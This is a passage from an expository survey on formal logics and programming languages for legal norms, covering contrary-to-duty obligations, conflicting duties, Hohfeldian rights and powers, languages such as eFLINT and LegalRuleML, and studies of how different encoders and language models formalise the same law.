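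The pairs alone do not solve the dog problem, since both norms apply when there is a dog and their conclusions contradict each other. *Constraints for Input/Output Logics* (2001) adds a filter that finds the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts, then keeps only the duties that all these sets produce. The ban requires there to be no dog, so it cannot belong to any such set once there is one. The other norm remains, so the owner must have a fence and a sign, as most people expect.

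But the answer depends on how the drafter wrote the norms. Suppose the drafter splits the ban into two pairs, (always, no fence) and (always, no dog). The dog rules out the second pair but not the first. There are now two largest consistent sets, one requiring no fence and the other requiring a fence and a sign. They share only the requirement "either no fence or a sign", which an owner with a dog and neither fence nor sign satisfies. So "There must be no fence and no dog" leads to different duties depending on whether it is written as one norm or two, though nobody would expect the split to matter.

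*A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) describes a program that can run these calculations for eight versions of the logic without the filter and 16 set-ups with it. Wiles, whose implementation uses the formalism behind a large encoding of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, left the filter out. He notes that people need the formal machinery most for reasoning about breaches, which his program does not handle.

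### "Work out, so eat plenty"

Cumulative transitivity lets a program chain norms together, but it can produce obligations that shouldn't follow. Parent and van der Torre (2014), in *Aggregative Deontic Detachment for Normative Reasoning*, borrow an example from the philosopher John Broome. You ought to exercise hard every day, and if you exercise hard every day, you ought to eat heartily. The rule implies that you ought to eat heartily even if you never exercise.

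The repaired rule keeps the earlier steps in the conclusion. If (a, x) means that x ought to be done when a holds, then (a, x) and (a and x, y) yield (a, x and y) instead of (a, y). For example, if you ought to exercise, and you ought to eat heartily if you exercise, then you ought to exercise and eat heartily, and eating alone does not fulfill that duty.

For this to work, the logic must drop the rule that allows weakening the output. Otherwise the program could infer "eat heartily" from "exercise and eat heartily" in one more step. Dropping the rule also helps by blocking the inference from "return your friend's car" to "return it or sell it". But Prakken and Sergot point out that a person told not to kill must surely be able to infer that he ought not to kill by strangling. That inference also weakens the output, so a designer who drops the rule would have to find another way to allow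 some of these inferences, perhaps with a separate list of more specific acts.

Chaining raises a further problem when the norms concern different people. Suppose John owes Peter $1,000, and if John pays, Peter must give him a receipt. Peter doesn't have to write a receipt yet, because John may never pay. The situation is different for an author whose page size requires 12-point text, if 12-point text requires a 10-point reference list. She can plan on both because she controls both. Pigozzi and van der Torre therefore work out each agent's duties separately. Each agent may assume that it will do its own duty, but not that others will do theirs. A purchasing agent with this rule would not issue a receipt just because someone else had a duty to pay.

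### Keeping a broken duty on record

Once there is a dog, the filtered version of input/output logic requires a fence and a sign but no longer outputs the ban on dogs. Sergot calls this loss of the broken duty the "drowning problem". Dropping the ban makes some sense if nobody can undo the breach. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) connects the filter to the idea that the facts are settled, so people can only have duties they can still fulfil. But a dog can leave, and even when a breach is permanent, somebody may need to know that it happened.

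Keeping the duty can cause an odd result of its own. If you should keep your promise, and should apologise if you don't, then after breaking it you seem to have a duty to keep your promise and apologise for not keeping it, which nobody can do. Parent and van der Torre, in *I/O Logics with a Consistency Check*, avoid both problems in a few steps:

1. Start from (always, keep the promise) and (promise not kept, apologise).
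2. Strengthen the input of the first pair to get (promise not kept, keep the promise). The duty survives its own breach.
3. Allow the conjunction of two duties only if their condition and both conclusions could all be true together. Here they could not, so the program never derives "keep the promise and apologise".

After the assistant fails to book Alice's room, its records would therefore contain the booking it still owes her and, separately, the apology. This version also has a complete set of derivation rules, which the filtered one lacks, so a program could show someone each step that led to a duty. But it omits the rules for weakening the output and for disjunction of inputs, and it needs a consistency check before it combines anything.

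Another system, by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, has separate operators for what ideally ought to be the case and what ought to be done now that things have gone wrong. The extra symbols can be hard to use. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026), Farjami, Redondi and Valentino had two older language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1, translate 103 short arguments into four logics, and a theorem prover then checked the arguments. GPT-4o did best with standard deontic logic, producing an argument that the prover accepted in about 78% of cases. The models made more syntax errors with the ranking-based logic and with Carmo and Jones's. This is only weak evidence against the richer logics, because newer models probably write cleaner formulas. The arguments were also mainly about conflicting reasons, default assumptions and words like "must", so the parts of those logics that handle breaches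 may rarely have been needed.

### Exceptions are different from breaches

Prakken and Sergot also have a version of the cottage regulations with an exception:

1. Fences are forbidden.
2. An owner who has a fence anyway must have a white one.
3. Owners of seaside cottages may have a fence.

A seaside owner with a fence has broken no rule. An inland owner with a white fence has followed the second rule but broken the first, so she still has to pay any fine for having a fence. A program that treated the second rule as an exception to the first would wrongly excuse her from that fine.

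Defeasible deontic logic is designed for exceptions. "Defeasible" means that new facts can take a conclusion away. Each rule has a condition and a conclusion, and a separate list specifies which rule is stronger when two of them disagree. A conclusion stands if some rule whose condition holds supports it, and if stronger rules defeat every applicable rule for the opposite. For the fence, two rules and one priority are enough:

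- r1: always, there must be no fence.
- r2: by the sea, there may be a fence.
- r2 is stronger than r1.

For an inland cottage, only r1 applies, so the ban stands. For a seaside cottage, both rules apply, but r2 defeats r1, so the owner may have a fence. The council can add another exception without anyone having to rewrite r1.

The rule about white fences (r3) conflicts with r1 when an inland cottage has a fence, because both rules apply and a white fence is still a fence. Without a priority between them, a cautious program would accept neither. If r3 has priority, the ban on fences no longer applies, and neither does the fine. The designer therefore has to mark r3 as a duty that arises when r1 is breached and leaves r1 in force.

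A system that ranks rules automatically can easily mistake a rule that applies after a violation for an exception. Many systems let the more specific rule win, so that "eat asparagus with your fingers" defeats "do not eat with your fingers". Parent and van der Torre (2017) point out in *Detachment in Normative Systems* that the rule for a fence that already exists is also more specific than the general ban on fences, so a specificity test would treat it as an exception.

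*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) writes exceptions into the general rules. In its example, killing a dog, Fido, is forbidden, but obligatory if he is gravely attacking a child. The method compares obligations in pairs and adds the condition of the more specific one to the general one as a constraint, so the ban applies only when Fido is not gravely attacking a child. Each rule is then clear on its own, but a set of 100 rules has 4,950 pairs to compare, and a new exception may require changes to old rules.

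Some exceptions also depend on what a person goes on to do. Ordinarily you should not take a child's bike from the street, but if a neighbour collapses and the nearest phone is a block away, you should take the bike to go and call for help. If you then ride it to the beach instead, the exception no longer applies and the ban returns. Parent and van der Torre call this "reinstatement". They cite work arguing that it holds for duties in the philosopher W. D. Ross's sense, which remain in force even when they are outweighed, but that it doesn't hold in general, for example under uncertainty.

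Even a complete set of priorities may not settle what to do. In an example from the philosopher John Horty, a priest tells you to turn the heating on, a bishop tells you to open the window, and a cardinal, who outranks both, tells you not to open the window if the heating is on. Parent and van der Torre compare three ways to apply the ranking:

- One gives "heating on, window open", which disobeys the cardinal.
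- Another gives "heating on, window shut", which follows the priest at the bishop's expense.
- The last gives only "window open", and leaves the heating off so that the cardinal's order never applies.

The last answer seems the most sensible here, but the ranking alone does not determine it. A designer also has to accept that conclusions are now provisional. An agent with no record that a cottage is by the sea will treat it as inland, and may later have to withdraw a notice.

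### Priorities from decided cases

Somebody has to supply the priorities. Horty infers them from past court decisions, developing a proposal by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond. Heydari and Leowald (2026) explain his account in *Closing the Loop* with the example of a bylaw that bans vehicles from a park.

Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle. The reason in favour was that it has a motor and can reach speeds dangerous to pedestrians. The reason against was that people ride it for recreation. In deciding as it did, the court ranked the danger above the recreation, and this ranking constrains later cases:

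- A motorised scooter presents the same danger, and people ride it for recreation too. The court must call it a vehicle, because the opposite decision would reverse the ranking.
- A child's tricycle is slow and recreational. The court must not call it a vehicle, because there is no reason on which the ban could rest.
- An ambulance is fast and motorised, but it also serves emergencies, and no court has weighed that reason yet. The court may decide either way, and its decision adds to the ranking.

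None of this required a definition of "vehicle". Heydari and Leowald expect that as decisions accumulate, fewer cases will be open like the ambulance case, so the open texture of words such as "vehicle" will matter less.

That depends on how often new cases bring new reasons. A delivery robot is motorised, slow and has nobody in charge of it, and the moped decision gives little guidance on how to weigh these facts. The encoder's choice of reasons also matters. If the encoder recorded the reason in the moped case as "motorised and fast", the decision does not affect a slow electric wheelchair, but if the encoder recorded only "motorised", the decision counts towards banning the wheelchair. Heydari and Leowald themselves base their proposed legal AI on rules instead of reasons, because they expect rules to be better suited to training language models.

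Still, the method helps an organisation that cannot list all its priorities in advance. A manager could decide which of two requests takes precedence when they conflict, and an assistant could follow the ranking those decisions imply. The assistant would have to ask again whenever a case contained a reason the manager had not considered.

### Two duties that conflict

US anti-terrorism law once required SWIFT, the international money-transfer network, to disclose certain customer information, while European law required it not to. In standard deontic logic this is a contradiction, because the logic does not allow something to be both obligatory and forbidden. Dropping that principle does not help much, as a short derivation shows:

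1. SWIFT must disclose the information.
2. So it must disclose the information or repaint its offices. (This weakens the first duty.)
3. It must not disclose the information.
4. So it must repaint its offices and not disclose the information. (This combines lines 2 and 3.)
5. So it must repaint its offices.

Any other act could replace the repainting. Parent and van der Torre call this "deontic explosion". Blocking it requires restricting either weakening or combination.

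Horty illustrated a drawback of restricting combination with a man called Smith, who ought to fight in the army or perform alternative national service, and who ought not to fight. Smith should be able to conclude that he ought to perform the alternative service, but he has to combine his two duties to reach that conclusion. If the logic keeps combination but drops weakening, he can at least conclude that he ought to perform the service and not fight.

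The logics described above treat SWIFT's problem in different ways:

| Approach | What SWIFT must do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | Everything, since the duties are contradictory | It is useless once a conflict occurs |
| Filtered input/output logic, keeping only duties that all the consistent sets share | Neither disclose nor keep the information back | It gives no guidance, and both duties drop out of the result |
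| The same logic, keeping every duty from any consistent set | Disclose, and also not disclose | One can no longer combine duties freely |
| Defeasible logic with a priority | Whichever duty ranks higher | Somebody must supply the ranking, and the weaker duty may leave no trace |
| Input/output logic with a consistency check | Disclose, and also not disclose, but never both together | It gives up weakening and does not pick a winner |

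When duties conflict, an agent has to choose which one to follow, but an auditor needs to see the duty it set aside. A system could meet both needs by keeping the full list of duties and applying priorities only when it chooses an action. Some duties are hard to rank, though. Pigozzi and van der Torre mention a person who has equal obligations to identical twins but can fulfil only one, and Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying with his ailing mother and joining the French Resistance.

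It is better to find conflicts before a system starts work, but this is harder than searching for contradictions. One test checks, for each condition the norms mention, whether the duties that follow from it are consistent. It catches rules that require both x and not-x whenever a is true. It also wrongly rejects the original cottage regulations, because a dog triggers both the ban on fences and the duty to have one. A stricter test requires that people can always fulfil their duties given the facts, but under that test every breach would count as a defect in the rules. A person therefore has to review the conflicts such a program finds and decide which are mistakes and which come from rules about breach.

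When duties conflict, it also matters to whom each duty is owed, which Hohfeld's scheme records and input/output logic leaves out. Suppose an assistant has promised Alice to book a room called Maple for three o'clock, and has promised Bob to leave Maple free. In the arrow notation for directed duties, these are O(assistant→Alice) E(assistant, Booked) and O(assistant→Bob) E(assistant, not Booked). If a priority favours Alice, the second duty still names Bob, so the assistant can ask him to release it from the promise. The basic pairs of input/output logic don't record who owes a duty or to whom, and Pigozzi and van der Torre's version for several agents adds only the person who must act. If the record contained only "leave Maple free", the assistant could tell that it had broken a duty, but not that it should apologise to Bob.

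## How do programming languages for norms represent rights, duties and powers?

To use the logic of duties in an AI system, someone has to write actual laws or agreements in a language that a computer can run. A well-known early attempt encoded the British Nationality Act 1981, which defines who is a British citizen. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated about 50 of its 73 pages into Prolog, a programming language in which people write rules of the form "A if B and C". Their rule for the first subsection amounts to this:

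- x is a British citizen if x was born in the UK on or after the day the act took effect and, at the time of the birth, a parent of x was a British citizen or had settled in the UK.

To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program works backwards from the conclusion to the conditions. It asks the user for Peter's date of birth and anything else that doesn't follow from another rule. For vague conditions, the simplest method is to give a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* adds that only a court or tribunal can settle what such terms mean, so a user who decides whether Peter meets these conditions may get a result that a court would reject.

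A student, Fariba Sadri, did the translation in two months without legal help, and the complete set has about 500 rules. The team often had to revise early rules because of later sections of the act. For example, one section makes children legitimate if their parents marry after the birth. Because this can change who legally counts as a child's father, the team had to add a date to every rule that mentioned a parent.

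The program consists almost entirely of constitutive norms. For example, a child who meets the conditions counts as a citizen without anyone having to do anything. Most of what the team left out concerned offences, legal proceedings and decisions at the discretion of the Secretary of State, the responsible minister. One would expect to find the act's duties and powers in these parts.

The program includes one power, but only as a condition. In special circumstances, the minister may treat a reference to twelve months in the act as a reference to six years. In Hohfeld's terms this is a power, and the applicant has the matching liability. Sergot and colleagues wrote one rule for the normal case and another that applies only if the minister has decided to extend the period. These rules are enough to work out who is a citizen, but they don't help an applicant's AI agent find out what the minister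 could still do for the applicant.

A language for norms needs definitions as well as duties and powers, because rewriting a definition as a duty can change the law. *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (2018) turns a rule about citizenship by birth into an obligation on the government to grant citizenship. This gives the government something to comply with, but a child who would have been a citizen at birth under the original rule now has to wait for a grant.

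Later languages in the same tradition cover more. *Logical English for Law* (Kowalski, Dávila and colleagues, 2023) describes Logical English, which uses the same kind of logic but reads like ordinary English and can express obligations, prohibitions and permissions.

### Interpreting, classifying and checking

eFLINT, a language from the University of Amsterdam, has duties and powers built in. According to van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2026), in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language eFLINT*, the name is short for "executable FLINT". FLINT is a notation for lawyers, who fill in a form for each act, duty or fact they find in a legal text, with slots such as "actor" and "interested party". eFLINT is the version that a computer can run.

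The designers divide the application of a rule into three steps:

1. **Interpretation.** Someone decides what the legal text means and writes it down as rules.
2. **Qualification.** Someone decides what the facts of a case count as under those rules.
3. **Assessment.** A program works out whether anybody has broken a rule and who now owes what.

Only assessment is automatic. People can disagree about the other two steps and may go to court over them. Suppose a man at an auction raises his hand to greet a friend. Deciding whether this counts as a bid is qualification, and a program can calculate what he owes only after someone has made that decision.

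### An auction, line by line

An auction is also the main example in the paper. David is the auctioneer, Alice, Bob and Chloe are bidders, and the first item is a watch. These are the most important lines of the code, with some details left out:

- `Fact bidder Identified by String` sets up a list of bidders, each with a name. The list starts empty, and `+bidder(Alice)` adds Alice to it.
- `+min-price-of(Watch, 100)` sets the minimum price of the watch.
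- `Act start-bidding Related to object` declares an act that someone can perform on an object.
- `Holds when auctioneer(actor)` means that only the auctioneer may perform it.
- `Creates display(object)` gives the effect of the act, which is that the object is now on display.
- `Act place-bid Actor bidder` declares another act, this time for bidders. A further condition requires the object to be on display and the price to be higher than any earlier bid.
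- `Physical raise-hand Syncs with place-bid` makes raising a hand count as placing a bid. This is a decision about qualification, which the programmer has made in advance for every case.
- `Duty payment-duty Holder bidder Claimant auctioneer` declares a duty that a bidder owes to the auctioneer.
- `Violated when undue-payment-delay()` specifies when the bidder has broken that duty.
- `Act end-bidding Holds when auctioneer(actor)` declares the act that closes the auction. Its effect is to create a payment duty for the highest bidder.

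The script then has Alice, Bob, Alice, Chloe and Bob raise their hands in that order. The first bid is 100 and each later one adds 20, so Bob's last bid is 180. When David ends the bidding, the program creates a duty for Bob to pay David 180. (The paper's explanation gives 140, because it assumes steps of 10 although the code has 20.)

The line for the payment duty represents a directed duty in Hohfeld's sense, and David holds the matching claim-right. Ending the auction is a power, because David changes what Bob owes by ending it. Earlier versions of eFLINT also had a slot for the recipient of an act, the person whose position the act changes. The designers now discourage its use, so a program has to identify that person from the act's effects. This is easy in the auction, because the new duty names Bob. But Markovich argued that whether a power exists can depend on whom it would affect,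 and a reader has to reconstruct that dependence from the code.

A real auction house would also need to extend the example. The code has no act of paying, so Bob's duty never ends, and no act that lets David waive the payment. Somebody also has to tell the program when a delay has become "undue". Van Binsbergen and colleagues consider this last gap useful, because the GDPR contains the same kind of phrase. In a project on medical data, they encoded parts of the GDPR with such terms left open, then used a hospital consortium's agreement to define them.

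### An act can be forbidden and still work

In eFLINT, an act has its effects even if the person performing it has no permission. Suppose Chloe announces that the bidding is over. The program records a violation because she is not the auctioneer, but it also creates Bob's duty to pay.

The designers chose this to keep permission and power separate. It gives the correct result for the owner of Whiteacre, who sells the field despite her promise to the neighbour, but the wrong one for the neighbour if he signs a deed to her field. To represent his disability, the programmer has to put the condition on the effect as well as the act, using eFLINT's `When Enabled` construct. A programmer who forgets to do this in effect gives everyone the power to sell the field.

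The same detail would matter for the office assistant that promised to book a room for Alice. A designer could declare a booking duty, with the assistant as holder and Alice as claimant, and a cancelling act that ends the duty. If "only Alice may cancel" is a condition on the act alone, a colleague's cancellation violates the rule but still ends the duty to book. The duty remains only if the rule is also a condition on the effect. Both versions would look reasonable to someone reading the code quickly.

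eFLINT has no term for an immunity. Alice would be immune from her colleague only because no act in the code allows him to end the duty. If somebody later added an act that lets team leaders clear the calendar, she would lose her immunity towards them, and the program would not treat this as a conflict. If her immunity were an explicit entry, a program could compare the new act with it and raise an alarm. One version of eFLINT can search for sequences of acts that lead to a given result, so a designer could use it to check whether anyone can end Alice's duty without her. But the designer would have to think of running that check.

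### One system in regular service

Van Binsbergen and colleagues evaluated eFLINT by comparing their experience with 11 software systems that use it against a list of requirements. Students, researchers and practitioners built these systems, and the paper labels eight of them proofs of concept. One system, a case-management program for civil servants, displayed buttons for the actions a civil servant or citizen could take at that point. It could also list their duties, such as supplying information or making a decision. When the rules changed, the buttons changed too.

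Only one of the 11 is in regular service. It is part of a Dutch data-exchange platform released in October 2025. It checks transactions against the platform's own rules and the GDPR's requirement of a lawful purpose for using personal data. In April 2026 its rules took up 1,543 lines. The newer implementation of eFLINT processed the most complex of four test scenarios, which contained 49 statements, in under four seconds, compared with about 19 seconds for the older one.

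This is good evidence that programmers can build working systems with eFLINT and that it can run fast enough. It is much weaker evidence that the rules are correct, because the evaluation does not compare the programs' decisions with those of lawyers or courts.

According to the paper, computer science students find the language fairly easy to learn, but lawyers who can't program cannot use it comfortably. They are supposed to use FLINT instead, and a programmer then has to complete the code generated from their forms. In one example, a form about contracting a marriage produces code that runs but can only record that a valid marriage exists, without saying whose, so it cannot represent one couple as married and another as unmarried.

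Other limits affect the reasoning itself:

- Neither implementation can report the chain of rules that led to a conclusion, which anyone who wants to contest a decision would need.
- The language treats an act as prohibited whenever it isn't permitted, and has no way to rank conflicting norms. A programmer who needs exceptions or priorities has to build them by hand.
- The older implementation sometimes makes an arbitrary choice. If a rule makes a bidder the auctioneer whenever nobody else is, it picks one bidder, and users can't predict which. The newer one returns every possible answer, so the user at least learns that something is wrong with the rule.

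### The GDPR in formulas

DAPRECO, a project based in Luxembourg, applied input/output logic to the GDPR. *Formalizing GDPR provisions in reified I/O logic*, by Robaldo, Bartolini and colleagues, describes the project's collection of rules as the largest freely available one in that logic. The project stores the rules in LegalRuleML, a standard format for marking up legal rules so that different programs can exchange them. In this format, "Every man is obliged to run" takes 18 lines, most of which open or close a label such as "if", "then" or "obligation". The logic is still needed to determine which duties follow from a set of facts because, as Wiles points out, such labels only provide structure.

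DAPRECO sorts its norms into obligations, permissions and constitutive norms. The constitutive norms apply first, and their results become input for the others. In an example from Wiles, signing a contract makes someone an employee (a constitutive norm), and an employee may enter the office (a permission). Because the two norms are separate, the definition of "employee" can change without anyone rewriting the rules about offices.

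The formulas also have to cope with time, negation and references to other norms, and this makes them long. Robaldo and colleagues use the example that anyone who is blond or isn't wearing a tie ought to leave the room. With shorter names for the terms, it becomes:

∀x ∀t ( ∃e₁ ∃e₂ ∃e₃ ∃e₄ ∃k [Exists(e₁, t) ∧ Or(e₁, e₂, e₃) ∧ Not(e₂, e₄) ∧ Wears(e₄, x, k) ∧ Tie(k) ∧ Blond(e₃, x)], ∃e₅ [Exists(e₅, t) ∧ Leaves(e₅, x, Room)] ) ∈ O

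Here ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is" and ∧ means "and". Inside the square brackets, the condition comes before the comma and the conclusion after it, and "∈ O" means that the pair is one of the obligations. Each e is an event or a state of affairs that the formula treats as a thing. The event e₄ is x wearing the tie k, e₂ is the absence of e₄, and e₃ is x being blond. The state e₁ holds when at least one of e₂ and e₃ does. Only e₁ has to exist at time t for the obligation to apply, and x then has to perform e₅, the act of leaving.

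Treating events as objects lets one norm refer to another. *Compliance checking in reified IO logic via SHACL* (2021) gives the example of a secretary who must write down that the manager is obliged to attend a meeting. The manager's obligation becomes an object that the secretary's obligation can refer to.

Robaldo and colleagues expect lawyers to help write such formulas, because each side is a list of simple statements joined by "and", and specialists define words like "or" and "not" separately. Wiles, who reprints the formula, thinks no lawyer will ever write it. He is probably right about lawyers working by hand, but software could do some of the translation.

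The formula does not represent the person to whom x owes the duty to leave. This matters more for data protection than for ties. If a company must send a woman a copy of her data, a formula of this kind can name her as the recipient, but it does not mark her as the holder of the claim-right, who could insist on getting the copy or release the company from its duty to send it.

LegalRuleML itself does better on this point. OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021), the official standard, has one label for the bearer of an obligation and another for an "auxiliary party", so an encoder can record both the company and the woman. An encoder can also rank rules and record competing interpretations of the same text, both of which eFLINT supports less directly.

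However, its label "Right" does not fit every legal right. OASIS defines a right as a permission for one party together with duties on others that let the first party exercise it. Gray's shrimp salad fits this definition if he may eat it and others must not interfere, but a tenant's claim-right that the landlord mend the roof does not, because the tenant isn't asking for permission to do anything. An encoder should write the tenant's right as an obligation, with the landlord as bearer and the tenant as auxiliary party.

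The standard has no label for a power. Its term "Authority" refers to a person or organisation that can create, endorse or enforce legal norms, such as a parliament, so it would be a strange way to record that Alice can release an assistant from its promise.

### Languages for narrower jobs

Catala is a language for laws that consist largely of calculations, such as tax and benefit rules. Lawyers and programmers can write it together. It has no built-in terms for permission, obligation or power, and calculating what someone owes in tax mostly doesn't require them.

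Symboleo is a language for contracts. Like eFLINT, it is based on Hohfeld's duties and powers, and it also has built-in terms for a contract's state. Researchers have translated Symboleo contracts into smart contracts, which are programs that carry out transactions on a blockchain.

ODRL is a widely used standard for policies about digital material, such as whether a customer may copy a film. Its vocabulary includes "obligation", but van Binsbergen and colleagues point out that this is closer to a permission, and the standard doesn't specify exactly what follows from a policy. Two programs could therefore draw different conclusions from the same policy.

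### Agreements as bundles of rights

Dong, van der Torre and Yu, in *Contrary-to-Duty Rights* (2025), propose a system that keeps a list of everyone's positions under an agreement and updates it whenever someone performs, breaches or revises the agreement. They take claim-rights and powers as basic in their notation and define duties, liberties, liabilities and immunities from these two.

Take a lease that requires the tenant to pay rent on the first of the month. It is now the fifth, and he hasn't paid. What happens next depends on how the parties set up the lease:

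- The landlord may automatically have a claim-right to a late fee.
- She may instead have a power to declare a breach, so that the tenant owes the fee only if she uses it.
- If the lease allows revision, the two of them may agree to move the date to the tenth. The tenant then has an immunity, because the landlord can no longer declare a breach over the original date.
- If an exception applies, such as an emergency that stopped the tenant's wages, the landlord cannot declare a breach at all.

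The landlord can declare a breach or the parties can revise the lease, but not both. Once she has declared a breach, the system records an immunity that stops the parties from escaping it by revising the lease. The system also records the source of each claim-right, so the tenant could find out whether he owes a fee because of the lease itself or because of something the landlord did. The system leaves every choice to the parties. An AI agent working for the landlord would see that it could declare a breach, propose a later date or wait, and it could ask her which she prefers.

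This covers Hohfeld's scheme better than the other languages do, and it treats a missed payment more realistically than a rule that imposes a fine every time. But it is only a proof of concept. Dong and colleagues leave its formal semantics (the exact account of when each formula is true) to later work, so nobody can yet prove that a program based on it reasons correctly.

One of their consistency rules is also too strict for everyday promises, because it doesn't allow a party to owe one person an act and someone else the opposite. The system therefore couldn't record both of the assistant's conflicting promises to Alice and Bob about the room called Maple.

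### Which positions each language can state

Several languages can name both parties to a duty. Fewer can represent powers, and only the proposal by Dong and colleagues has an explicit term for immunity. In the others, a program can at most infer an immunity from the absence of a power, as with Alice and eFLINT.

| Language | Claim-right and duty | Liberty | Power | Immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
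| Prolog, as used for the British Nationality Act | No, it defines who is a citizen | No | Only as a condition in a rule | No |
| eFLINT | Yes, with holder and claimant | As permission to perform an act, but not towards a particular person | Yes, as an act that changes duties or other positions | No term, only the absence of a power |
| LegalRuleML | Yes, as an obligation with a bearer and an auxiliary party | Yes, as a permission | No term | No term |
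| DAPRECO's input/output logic | Duty only, with no separate place for the claimant | As a permission, with no separate place for the other party | No term, though a constitutive norm can give an act a legal effect | No term |
| Catala | No term | No term | No term | No term |
| Symboleo | Yes | No separate term | Yes | No separate term |
| ODRL | An "obligation" that is closer to a permission | Yes, as a permission | No general term | No term |
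| Rights bundles of Dong and colleagues | Yes, with both parties | Yes, with both parties | Yes, with both parties | Yes, with both parties |

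## Do different encoders turn the same law into the same rules?

An encoder, which may be a lawyer, a programmer or a language model, has to translate a law before any of these languages can represent it. Two careful encoders can turn the same text into different rules, sometimes without either making a mistake.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why with the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart used the term open texture to describe how ordinary words have clear cases but meanings that don't settle every new case in advance. He did not think better drafting could remove open texture, because lawmakers can't foresee every case and often have no settled aim for the ones they didn't think of.

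A program must still either ban or allow bicycles. One encoder might define a vehicle as anything with a motor that carries people, and another as anything with wheels that people ride. Both definitions cover cars, but only the second covers bicycles, and the council could have meant either. Nobody who understood the rule could defend a definition that let cars in.

The third definition is an error. The first two reflect different interpretations, and competent readers could defend either. Encoders can correct an error themselves, but someone with the authority to decide, such as the council or a court, must choose between defensible interpretations.

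### Fifty-two programmers and a speed limit

A speed limit seems to leave little room for either kind of disagreement. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes an experiment that tested this. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and three academics at West Point, the US military academy, gave computer science students two weeks to write programs that issue mock speeding tickets. All the students used the same record of a Toyota Prius's speeds on a commute and the same speed limits for the route. One group had to implement "the letter of the law". Others also received a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

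Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability* reports that the 52 programmers worked separately, and that their programs issued anywhere from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit for the same hour of driving. If a driver stayed slightly above the limit for five minutes and the sensor took a reading every second, one program would count a single offence and another would count 300.

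The programmers had to decide how many offences a long stretch of speeding amounts to, even though the meaning of "speed" was clear. The law didn't specify a number, because a police officer with a speed gun rarely has to count. The programmers also had to decide whether to allow a margin. On hilly roads the car went over the limit even with its cruise control set exactly to it, and most officers would ignore a few miles per hour.

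The range of results doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from error. The programmers had no legal training, and some may have misread the law or written faulty code. But one ticket per stretch and one ticket per reading are both defensible if the law doesn't specify which to issue, so programmers who made no mistakes could still have disagreed. Hartzog and his colleagues recommended that the legislature or the police draft a specification and test the software rigorously, which would take the choice away from the programmer.

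### Finding the parties

To write a directed duty, an encoder has to find the duty in the text, who bears it, and to whom it is owed. *Legal Text Interpretation* (Peters and Wyner, 2016) describes a tool that marks these parts in EU directives for a legal expert to correct. In a sentence that begins "The consumer shall return to the supplier any sums", the tool correctly marked the consumer as the bearer and the supplier as the other party. It also marked "sums" as the other party, which the expert had to delete.

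Peters and Wyner tested the tool on a directive about selling financial services at a distance and another about fireworks and similar articles. They counted a sentence as a duty only if it named a manufacturer, supplier or consumer who had to act. This excluded a sentence requiring labels to include the manufacturer's name, because it doesn't specify who has to print the label. They found 56 duties and evaluated 20 of them. The tool was worse at finding the person to whom a duty was owed than at finding the other parts, partly because the directives seldom named that person. So the encoder often has to supply the information that Hohfeld's scheme most depends on, which is to whom each duty is owed.

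Later work used trained classifiers, which learn from examples that people have labelled. In *The Limits of Annotation in Machine Learning a Documents Hohfeldian Legal Entities*, Izzidien (2021) applied 2,400 labels by hand to the parties to legal relations and trained a classifier on them. It reached an F1 score of 80.1%, a measure that combines the share of the classifier's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it finds. Extrapolating from this result, Izzidien estimated that capturing every party in a document would take over a million labels, and doubted that the approach was feasible.

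Izzidien had more success identifying the kind of legal relation. In *Using the interest theory of rights and Hohfeldian taxonomy*, a classifier distinguished claim-rights and duties from liberties and no-claims with 92.5% accuracy, though only on UK policy texts about religious discrimination.

The estimate of a million annotations matters less now, because language models can attempt the task without labelled examples. But they too have been worse at identifying the parties than the relation. In *LexRel*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave models the facts of Chinese civil cases and a list of 265 types of legal relation, most of which are kinds of contract or liability rather than Hohfeld's positions. The best model, o3-mini, had an F1 score of 76.2% for the type of relation but only 38.2% for its details, which include the parties and their rights and obligations. Newer models would probably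 do better on both.

Six legal experts prepared the answers for that test by correcting drafts from another language model. Each expert had 200 cases, and 1,140 remained after 60 without a clear legal relation were removed, so apparently only one expert labelled each case. The answers therefore can't show where a second expert would have disagreed. Legal data sets generally have this problem. *I beg to differ* (2024) points out that much of the work of courts is settling disagreements that come partly from different interpretations of the same document, and a data set with one correct answer per case can't record those disagreements.

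### Nine models and the same EU laws

In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) studied such disagreements directly by asking nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to formalise ten provisions of EU law on subjects such as data protection, consumer contracts and AI. Each model wrote a tree of yes-or-no conditions, joined by words like "and" and "or", to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the law prohibits an AI system.

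To see how the comparison works, suppose two encoders agree that the park rule has something to do with emergencies and permits:

- Encoder A bans a vehicle unless it is on an emergency call or has a permit.
- Encoder B bans a vehicle unless it is on an emergency call and has a permit.

The two trees look almost the same, but they disagree on two of the eight possible combinations of answers about the three conditions (vehicle, emergency, permit): a vehicle on an emergency call without a permit, and a vehicle with a permit but no emergency. A program called a SAT solver can find such disagreements even when there are too many combinations to check by hand. Vernie and Grabmair first used Claude Opus 4.6 to match conditions that meant the same thing in different trees. They then ran the solver on each pair of trees and had the model turn selected disagreements into short stories for a lawyer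 to read.

The nine models produced 360 pairs of trees, 304 of which had enough in common for a meaningful comparison. Only about half of these pairs gave the same result in every case. Structural similarity between two trees barely predicted how often they disagreed (rank correlation 0.09), so a reviewer who sees that two encodings look similar learns little about whether they will treat people the same way.

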